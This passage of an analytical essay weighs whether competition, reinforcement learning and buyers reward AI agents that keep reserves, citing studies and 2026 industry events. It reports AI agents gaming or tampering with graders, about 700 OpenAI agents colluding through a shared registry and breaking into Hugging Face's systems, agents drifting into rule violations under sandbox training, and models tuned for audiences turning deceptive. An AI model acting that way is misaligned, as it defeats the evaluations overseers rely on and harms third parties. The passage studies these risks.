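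The calculation assumes that the fates of the 20 agents are independent. If they share a risk, they protect the lineage less. Rescue can also come too late for a business. If one successful copy founds the recovery, Orr and Unckless's formulas imply that the population keeps shrinking for about 69 generations and reaches a low of about 630 agents. A developer who needs half of the original customers to cover fixed costs would close long before then.

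*Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* credits the term evolutionary rescue to Gomulkiewicz and Holt. They found that rescue is most likely in large, genetically diverse populations that are not too poorly adapted to the new conditions, and later laboratory experiments supported this, according to *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*. A market filled with copies of one lean agent is large but not diverse. Its developers could still bring back a stored hedged model if the storage survives the shock and someone can pay to restart the model.

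### Estimating the shock rate from a few events

Comparing lean and hedged agents requires an estimate of how often shocks occur. The first step, before looking at the record, is to define a shock by the damage it does, such as the loss of at least half of all unhedged copies. The estimated rate is then the number of separate events divided by the years observed. A thousand agents that fail on the same day for the same reason count as one event. Similarly, ten copies of an agent observed for ten years in one market provide ten years of evidence about shared shocks, not a hundred.

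The count also determines the margin of error. If shocks occur independently and at a constant rate, the standard 95 percent range for the true rate, as a multiple of the estimate, is as follows:

| Shocks counted | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.8 |

For example, two shocks in 20 years give an estimate of 0.1 per year, with a range from 0.012 to 0.36. If the yearly rate is r and a generation lasts T years, the chance of at least one shock per generation is 1 − e^(−rT). With annual generations, the range for that chance is about 1 to 30 percent.

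The last step is to calculate the long-run growth rates at both ends of the range. For the trading agents, the lean lineage grows faster at 1 percent and the hedged one at 30 percent, so we can't tell from the record which is better. If shocks continued at one every ten years, it would take about 120 years of data to put the whole range above the 4.9 percent threshold. Official stress scenarios can help estimate the damage from a shock, but they usually don't include how often to expect one.

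The true uncertainty is often larger than this range, because shock rates change and shocks can come in clusters. Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby (2014), in *Courting disaster*, found that populations do better by diversifying quickly when a single disaster strikes a large part of the population, but slowly when disasters tend to come in series. In a series, the types that survived one disaster are well placed to survive the next. A developer who expects further shocks soon after the first should therefore be slow to replace the surviving hedged agents with lean ones.

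If the record contains no shocks, a useful upper limit on their annual rate is three divided by the number of years observed. Ten years without a shock are consistent with a rate as high as 0.3 per year, or a 26 percent chance of a shock in each annual generation. A buyer of trading agents would need 60 generations without a shock to rule out a chance above 4.9 percent with the same confidence. By then, a hedged lineage that began with half the market would have about 0.02 percent of it.

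## Finding out what training rewards

Developers shape an agent's behavior before any customer sees it. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then usually trains it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring actions more likely. The scores can favor a lean agent without anyone intending it. If every simulated market in training is calm, holding a reserve only lowers an agent's score. Similarly, a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing.

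### How reward changes a model

The simplest version of this procedure is an algorithm called REINFORCE. In a situation *s*, the model assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each possible action *a* and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The grader returns a reward R. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where η is a small step size and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. If the reward is above the baseline, the parameters move in that direction, and if it is below, they move the opposite way. Over many repetitions, the average reward rises.

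Training uses the reward to update the model, but the model doesn't have to represent the reward. Suppose a developer rewards purchasing agents for the money they save on each order. One agent might learn to pick the lowest price, while another learns to predict which order the grader will score highest. As long as both pick the same suppliers, they earn the same rewards. But if the grader has a flaw, such as counting a canceled order as a saving, the second agent may start placing orders just to cancel them. Training could have produced either agent because, as Brennan and colleagues point out, selection acts only on what an agent does.

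They also describe an incident that looks like aiming at reward. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a software registry that all of them could reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Independent investigators found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system instead of solving the tasks. But they also recorded some agents refusing or holding back, and their observations do not establish how the agents acquired any of these habits.

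### General search or a bundle of heuristics

A model that earns high rewards might be a maximizer that searches through many candidate actions, or it might contain many heuristics, each linking a kind of situation directly to a response.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and coauthors, argued that training favors search. Complex tasks need complex behavior, but training tends toward simple solutions. Search is a compact way to produce complex behavior because the model only has to store how to look for a good action, not the right action for every case. Search also transfers across tasks because it can work out the important features of a new environment when the model encounters it.

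The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* replies that the shortest program is rarely the best one when computation is limited. For example, the shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation per step, and any it uses to compare candidates can't be used to run a better policy. Modern networks also have so many parameters that they are under little pressure to be compact. The essay therefore argues that a diffuse bundle of heuristics is more likely than inner search, except on tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving randomly generated mazes.

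One commenter on the essay expects models to learn heuristics about what usually works and use them to search more efficiently. This mixture seems more plausible now that developers train models to reason at length before they answer. A model that can write thousands of tokens can do much more computation than a single step allows, and it can compare plans in its written reasoning. But where users pay for every token, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, competition may push models back toward quick rules.

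### Splitting errors into bias and variance

An effective maximizer should pursue its objective steadily, even when the objective is wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how steady models are by asking them the same questions at least 30 times and splitting the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

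For a single software test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a high value can describe a model that is nearly always right. A model that passes in 27 of 30 runs has an average score of 0.9 against a target of 1. Its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90 percent. A model that passes in only 3 runs has the same variance but a squared bias of 0.81, so its error-incoherence is 10 percent.

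The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed problems in real software, and responded to safety questions, such as ones about being disconnected. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

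As Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance. The rise was noisy and did not appear in Llama 3 models on general-knowledge questions.

The researchers also trained small models to act as optimizers by finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, much steeper in some directions than in others. A conventional algorithm produced 20,000 example paths of 4,096 small steps each. Models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict the next step from the current position, writing the numbers digit by digit. Each model then started from 4,096 new points and took 2,048 steps from each, basing every step on its own previous ones.

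Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over a long sequence. One reason may be that small deviations add up unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers to a question reduced o4-mini's variance but not its bias. Agents usually can't average actions they have already taken, such as placing an order.

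### Objections to the "hot mess"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues on the forum LessWrong that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a superhuman system with tiny errors could be very incoherent. He also notes that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of five groups of questions. He objects that the small models in the optimizer experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about which goals a capable system would pursue.

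In a reply, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. A later version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, still expects measured trends to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

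*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link with reasoning length. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

Splitting errors into bias and variance helps in judging shared risk, because copies of a model have the same bias but vary independently. If larger models lose bias faster than variance on hard problems, their remaining failures should be somewhat less likely to occur in every copy at once. But these tests did not include market crashes, when the bias could be much larger.

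### Do models have consistent preferences?

Other researchers have looked for signs of a single objective in the choices models make. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random noise. If outcome *x* has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², the fitted probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

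Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula fitted larger models better. They also had more definite preferences, and the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, like the fruit trader's, fell below 1 percent in the largest.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter test to seven open-weight models. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. If these choices came from one ranking with equally noisy utilities, the model must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this condition more often than chance could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so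 it is consistent with some of these violations, but it rules out cycles, and Chawla and colleagues found examples of those too.

They suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones at different times. If three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, are equally likely, the model will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Such mixtures often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings varied by subject as well as by model. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for moral dilemmas and about three for judging jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B needed about three for the dilemmas and one for the jokes.

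Models' answers can also become inconsistent when the question format changes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the customer would pay at most $300 for one room and $380 for another, the second should be worth $80 more to them in a direct comparison. The models' separate estimates often disagreed with their direct comparisons, and repeating the questions did not remove the disagreement. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether the models have their own.

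Even a consistent ranking might not guide what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) confirmed that seven models had stable rankings, which predicted about 94 percent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to make an effort, the judges preferred that work 76.8 percent of the time, so the models were able to do better.

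Larger models seem to give more consistent answers when asked to choose between outcomes. This is weak evidence that they will work toward the outcomes they choose, and even weaker evidence that they will do so without keeping a reserve.

### Three ways to weigh a task against a rule

Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for choosing between a task and a rule of conduct when the two conflict.

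The task-only policy always completes the task, so it does best in a sandbox, a training environment whose automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished. Copies that obey the rule leave no successors there, so after 22 generations a lineage that reserves 10 percent of its copies for good conduct is a tenth the size of a task-only rival. Outside the sandbox, the task-only lineage lasts only until people first reward conduct, which takes five generations on average in the earlier 80/20 example.

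The fixed-weight policy adds up the two considerations. It completes the task with probability

σ(θ_T · u_T − θ_C · u_C),

where u_T is how much is at stake in the task, u_C is how much is at stake in the rule, θ_T and θ_C are weights that the designer sets, and σ turns the result into a probability. In one simulated environment, people never accept a violation when u_C is 2 or more. The best weights there are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With u_C at 2.5, the agent breaks the rule 0.5 percent of the time if u_T is 1, 29 percent if it is 3, and 97 percent if it is 5. A valuable enough task can therefore buy the violation. Setting the task's weight to zero prevents this, but the agent then completes the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

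For each kind of situation, the learned policy counts how many times it has come up (*n*) and how many of those times people rewarded the task (*k*). It then completes the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). Over time this approaches the frequency with which people reward the task, which is also the best mixture for the lineage. After 20,000 generations in the simulation, the learned policy lost about 0.005 of growth per generation relative to the ideal, compared with 0.074 for the best fixed weights. It overtook the fixed weights after about 1,260 generations.

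An agent's learned good conduct can also wear off. Suppose people have rewarded good conduct 100 times in a situation, and the developer then trains the agent in a sandbox that rewards only the task. The chance of a violation starts at 1 percent, then rises to 11 percent after 12 exposures to the situation in the sandbox and 50 percent after 100.

| Earlier exposures that rewarded conduct | Sandbox exposures until a violation is likelier than not to have occurred | Sandbox exposures until half of all choices are violations |
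|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 12 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 1,000 |

These figures assume that an evaluator checks one decision per exposure. With 100 copies acting at once, a first violation becomes likely after four exposures, even if 1,000 earlier exposures rewarded good conduct. An agent that gives recent experience more weight has even less protection. If each new exposure moves it a tenth of the way toward the latest result, seven sandbox exposures reverse its behavior, no matter how much good conduct it learned before.

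Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in the same environments. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, and others used REINFORCE to learn to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on the newest example, while others also replayed their whole history.

Only the predicting network with full replay came close to people's tradeoffs. After 21 sandbox exposures per situation, it broke the rule only 12 percent of the time in cases where people never accept a violation. The predicting networks without replay broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four exposures. REINFORCE networks tended to settle on whichever action was rewarded more often and take it every time. In the sandbox, they kept obeying the rule if they had full replay, but abandoned it completely within ten exposures if they didn't. Language models are far larger and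 go through several kinds of training, so these networks only illustrate what could happen.

### How reinforcement learning can narrow behavior

The REINFORCE networks lost variety because a mixture never earns more on average than its best single action. Variety can also shrink when several solutions are equally good. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent of the time, and gives a wrong answer the remaining 30 percent. Both methods always earn the full reward, but the model tries A more often, so A receives more reinforcement. If the model has a separate score for each option and the updates are small, then by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1 percent, A has risen to 96 percent and B has fallen to 3 percent. If training continues long enough, B disappears. Losing B does no harm until the model faces a problem that only B can solve.

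Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the usual form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so methods A and B keep their six-to-one ratio. But some wrong answers remain, and reducing them further requires a weaker penalty or a larger reward.

Real models may not narrow this far. Hägele and colleagues found that reasoning models still varied a great deal from run to run, though they cite work by Schmied and coauthors in which reinforcement learning made models greedier. Chawla and colleagues expected that training a model to behave well might make its tastes more uniform, but five of their seven models still needed more than one ranking to describe their taste in jokes. But variety in jokes or answers doesn't guarantee variety in how copies prepare for a crash.

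### Putting shocks into training

Whether adding crashes to the training environment produces a hedged agent depends on how frequent the crashes are and on the form of the reward. In the earlier example of lean and hedged trading agents, suppose the developer rewards each copy with its growth factor. REINFORCE favors the higher average, so it produces a lean agent unless crashes make up more than 21 percent of training episodes. A realistic simulation with crashes in 10 percent of episodes would therefore still train the agent to go without a reserve, even though a hedged lineage grows faster when all copies crash together. If the developer rewards the logarithm of the growth factor instead, the threshold falls to 4.9 percent.

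In adversarial training, someone searches for conditions in which the agent fails, which raises the share of bad episodes. Raising it to 25 percent would be enough to produce a hedged agent under the first reward. But if crashes actually occur in only 1 percent of generations, that agent's lineage grows at 0.258 per generation, compared with 0.371 for the lean lineage. A developer who trains agents for rare disasters may therefore lose the market to one who doesn't.

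Replaying old lessons preserves bad habits as well as good ones. When Brennan and colleagues put the sandbox first, the predicting network with full replay still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 generations of human feedback. The one without replay fell below that level within about 30 generations.

A developer can also build in a prohibition that no later training can change. This works well if the prohibition is right. But if people reward the forbidden action 5 percent of the time, a lineage that never takes it has about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving 139 encounters with that situation. A lineage of 100 copies that starts without a strong assumption and learns has a 92 percent chance of surviving them.

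### Telling a maximizer from a bundle of rules

Good performance in familiar conditions doesn't reveal how an agent chooses, so an evaluator has to change something and see how the behavior responds.

| What the evaluator changes | Expected from a maximizer | Expected from a bundle of rules |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a task that requires breaking a rule | More violations as the value rises | The same rate at every value |
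| The route to the goal, by blocking the usual one | A switch to another route that works | More attempts at the usual one |
| The wording or format of a choice | Answers that fit one ranking | Answers that depend on the format |
| The outcome that good work brings about | Better work for outcomes it ranks higher | Work of the same quality |
| The time available for thinking | Better choices, as it compares more options | Little change |

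Brennan and colleagues propose the first of these tests, but their results show it can mislead. Their REINFORCE networks never broke the rule in the tested situations when task values were within the training range. At twice the largest training value, the networks broke it 83 percent of the time without replay and 69 percent with it, although nobody had given them a formula for weighing the task against the rule. A rise outside the training range may therefore be an extrapolation error. A flat response is also ambiguous, because a maximizer that values the rule above everything else would never break it either. An agent that fails to find another route may only lack the ability. Several tests that agree are much more convincing than any single test.

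None of the five tests shows whether an agent keeps a reserve. To test this, the evaluator can raise the chance of ruin and adjust the other payoffs to keep the average profit the same. A bettor who maximizes expected money will not change the stake, while one who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth will reduce it. A purchasing agent that always gives a fifth of its orders to a second supplier will keep doing so whether the risk of fire is one in a thousand or one in three.

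## Finding out what buyers and investors reward

Suppose a company wants an AI model to answer its customers' questions. It can choose a model that answers nearly everything and is sometimes wrong, or one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Abstaining is a small hedge because it gives up a possible lucky guess to avoid a harmful error. The company's choice depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone there notices errors before signing the contract.

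### When abstaining pays

Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and deducts *c* points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *q* of being right can expect

*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)

points from answering. This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, when *q* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If a test deducts nothing for wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds that most tests of language models are scored this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test makers choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the instructions, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. Because the instructions state the threshold,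 a single model could do best at every threshold.

The same formula applies to a business. If a right answer saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $45 in refunds, *c* is 9, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates how confident a model must be to answer a question when it isn't given a threshold. In 1,000 trials, Google's Gemma 27B tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39 percent. That threshold would be right if a correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned zero, and an error lost about 0.63. The model abstained more often when the researchers stated a higher threshold, so buyers may be able to adjust this kind of hedging with an instruction.

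### Models that guess and models that don't

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so *c* is 1. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly.

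Leading models differed widely on this measure in the fall of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a hallucination rate of 4 percent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. It lists an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. The difference implies that the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 57 percent.

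Frequent guessing did not keep Fable 5.2 from the top of the ranking, since its accuracy and its net score were both the highest of any model. A model that knew only 68 percent of the answers and guessed wrongly on 4 percent of the rest would have the same net score. Other penalties would separate them:

| Points deducted per error | Score with Fable 5.2's results | Score of the cautious model |
|---|---|---|
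| 0 | 79 | 68 |
| 1 | 67 | 67 |
| 3 | 43 | 64 |
| 9 | −29 | 56 |

The table assumes that neither model changes its behavior when the penalty changes. A student who wants help with a quiz would prefer the first model, and the company that pays $45 in refunds would prefer the second.

Developers sell both kinds of model, so competition has not eliminated either habit. This is only weak evidence of what buyers want, because they also choose models for price, speed and coding ability. A model that abstains on obscure facts also may not be cautious in other tasks. For example, a trading agent might decline to guess the date of a treaty but still invest all its capital in one stock.

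Developers seem to think that reliability sells. OpenAI included a hallucination rate in its launch post for an earlier Astra model. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the post that the figure changed from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours of publication. OpenAI said its corrections gave the best estimate of the model's performance. Buyers learn little from such a figure unless they know how it was calculated. For example, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is 12 percent as a share of all questions and 57 percent as a share of those it failed to answer correctly.

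### Ceilings and floors

A model's score on a test that runs each question only once also doesn't show how often the model fails at tasks it can do. Running each question several times separates the model's ceiling, the share of questions it gets right at least once, from its floor, the share it gets right every time.

Worst-case performance matters more to someone who buys an agent than to someone who asks a chatbot one question. If an agent has a 97 percent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step task without an error only 54 percent of the time.

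But a model with a high floor can still create shared risk. Suppose two models each answer 97 percent of questions correctly. One always fails the same 3 percent, while the other fails a random 3 percent on each attempt. If a question counts only when a model answers it correctly five times out of five, the first scores 97 percent and the second about 86. A buyer who wants consistency will choose the first model, but if a thousand firms use it, they will all fail on the same questions.

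### Models tuned to win an audience

Buyers may also reward something other than accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models that competed before simulated audiences to sell products, win votes or attract engagement on social media. They measured how the models' messages changed.

| Setting | Gain | Change in the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
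| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

These changes occurred even when the researchers told the models to be truthful. The percentages are relative, so if one post in a hundred contained disinformation before, about three in a hundred would afterward.

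Sales, votes and engagement measure how an audience reacts to a message, not what later happens to the people who believed it. A real seller may have to pay refunds or lose repeat customers. Suppose deceptive advertising raises a company's annual sales by 6.3 percent but risks a scandal that wipes out a full year's sales. The company still sells more on average unless the chance of such a scandal is above about 6 percent a year. Like a lean strategy, such deception brings a small regular gain and a rare large loss.

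In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, by contrast, accuracy rose when agents immediately lost money for errors. So whether competition rewards honesty depends partly on how soon an agent's errors cost its owner money.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Developers compete for capital and the technological lead as well as for customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

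A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the next team can overtake it only by reducing its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

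*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore takes precautions only up to this limit, or takes all of them if the limit is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, *s* is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the enmity is 0.5 instead, the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

More competitors increase the risk of disaster because the leader's margin tends to be smaller. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the risk increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

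*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, later modeled a race with many rounds, in which developers imitate successful strategies. If a team can achieve supremacy soon, teams that ignore safety win and society is worse off. If supremacy takes much longer, unsafe teams have more time to suffer setbacks, and under some conditions society would even benefit from more risk-taking.

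Customers who value safety would also change the result. Suppose their business gives a developer enough money for research to recover a share *b* of the speed it loses to precautions. In the first model, the limit then becomes

*s* ≤ Δ/(*e*(1 − *b*)).

If *b* is one half, the leader can take twice as many precautions. If *b* reaches 1, neglecting safety no longer helps anyone catch up. Liability for harm could have a similar effect by making neglect more expensive.

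Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long hoped for something like this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety, but he also warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 give some evidence for both.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2023 policy on catastrophic risks committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but it replaced this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

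Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes that its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The first promise closely resembles the race model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

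However, the change was smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy already had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards, and that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in use. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerously capable, since doing so could trigger a pause. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

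Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, pausing alone while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Its decision is therefore evidence only of what a developer expected competition to do.

Less expensive precautions had spread. Anthropic (2026) reported that it introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such policies. Developers seem to have been able to adopt these hedges and stay competitive, but Anthropic doubted that they could do the same with a long pause.

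### The delay in November

By the summer, many employees of AI companies were asking for help to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of them, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company did pause its own training that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

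Anthropic announced a delay on November 30 without such an incident. It postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

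The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research during the delay.

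Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

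These forecasts do not measure what the delay costs Anthropic in sales. A customer who wants the best model available in March may not care when AI research becomes fully automated, and could switch to a competitor during a six-week gap. But if the delay also costs little in sales, it is weak evidence that competition permits expensive safety measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

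### How investors responded

Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, and Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) puts the rise at 12 percent later that day.

It is less clear that investors rewarded the delay. The price could have risen for other reasons, and Nolan notes that rumors had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have thought the delay too short to matter. A single day's movement in one stock can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare many delays of different lengths, announced when there was no other important news.

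Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier. The day before the offering, critics organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI, weakening its safety pledges, and using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It attracted more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*). The offering still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest on record.

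Amodei and these critics agree that a reputation for safety is commercially useful, but they disagree about whether Anthropic deserves it. If investors and customers cannot tell whether the precautions behind that reputation work, competition will reward the reputation either way.

### Buyers who pay for reliability

Reputation can still improve conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and something similar sometimes happens with customers. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the argument, but he describes a plausible way for a hedge to make up for its competitive disadvantage.

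Professional buyers also have strong reasons to avoid serious errors. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that it developed with Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers. The test has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. Work that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is far stricter than a net score in which one right answer offsets one wrong answer, and it suggests that some people who serve lawyers consider a single material hallucination disqualifying.

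Large firms with reputations to protect buy from developers whose models often guess. Anthropic has announced an agreement to make Claude available to all of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG's more than 276,000 employees. KPMG may still prefer reliable models, since it may check Claude's work or restrict its use, but the agreement doesn't show that KPMG chose Claude for its reliability.

Whether a buyer can reward reliability also depends on the buyer's size. Suppose one agent makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 tasks, a more expensive rival does so in one of every 10,000, and each error costs $50,000. A bank that assigns 10,000 tasks a year can expect ten errors from the cheaper agent and one from the rival, so it should be willing to pay up to $450,000 a year more for the rival. The bank will also soon record enough errors to notice the difference.

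A small firm that assigns 100 tasks a year should be willing to pay up to $4,500 more for the more reliable agent. But it has a 90 percent chance of going a year without seeing a serious error from the cheaper one, so it may conclude that the extra money buys nothing. Large buyers can therefore reward reliability that small buyers overlook, and small buyers can benefit if they learn from large buyers' records.

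This works for errors that occur separately and often enough to count. A market crash is different, because 10,000 tasks in a calm year give the bank only one year of evidence about crashes. The bank could pay a premium for an agent that almost never makes a mistake in ordinary work and still get one that holds no reserve.

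## Checking the answer against the record of automated trading

Trading firms have competed through software for decades. They replace their strategies quickly, borrow ideas from rivals, and often learn within hours what a mistake has cost. They have also been through several shocks, so their record is a good test of how competition affects reserves.

### How strategies live off one another

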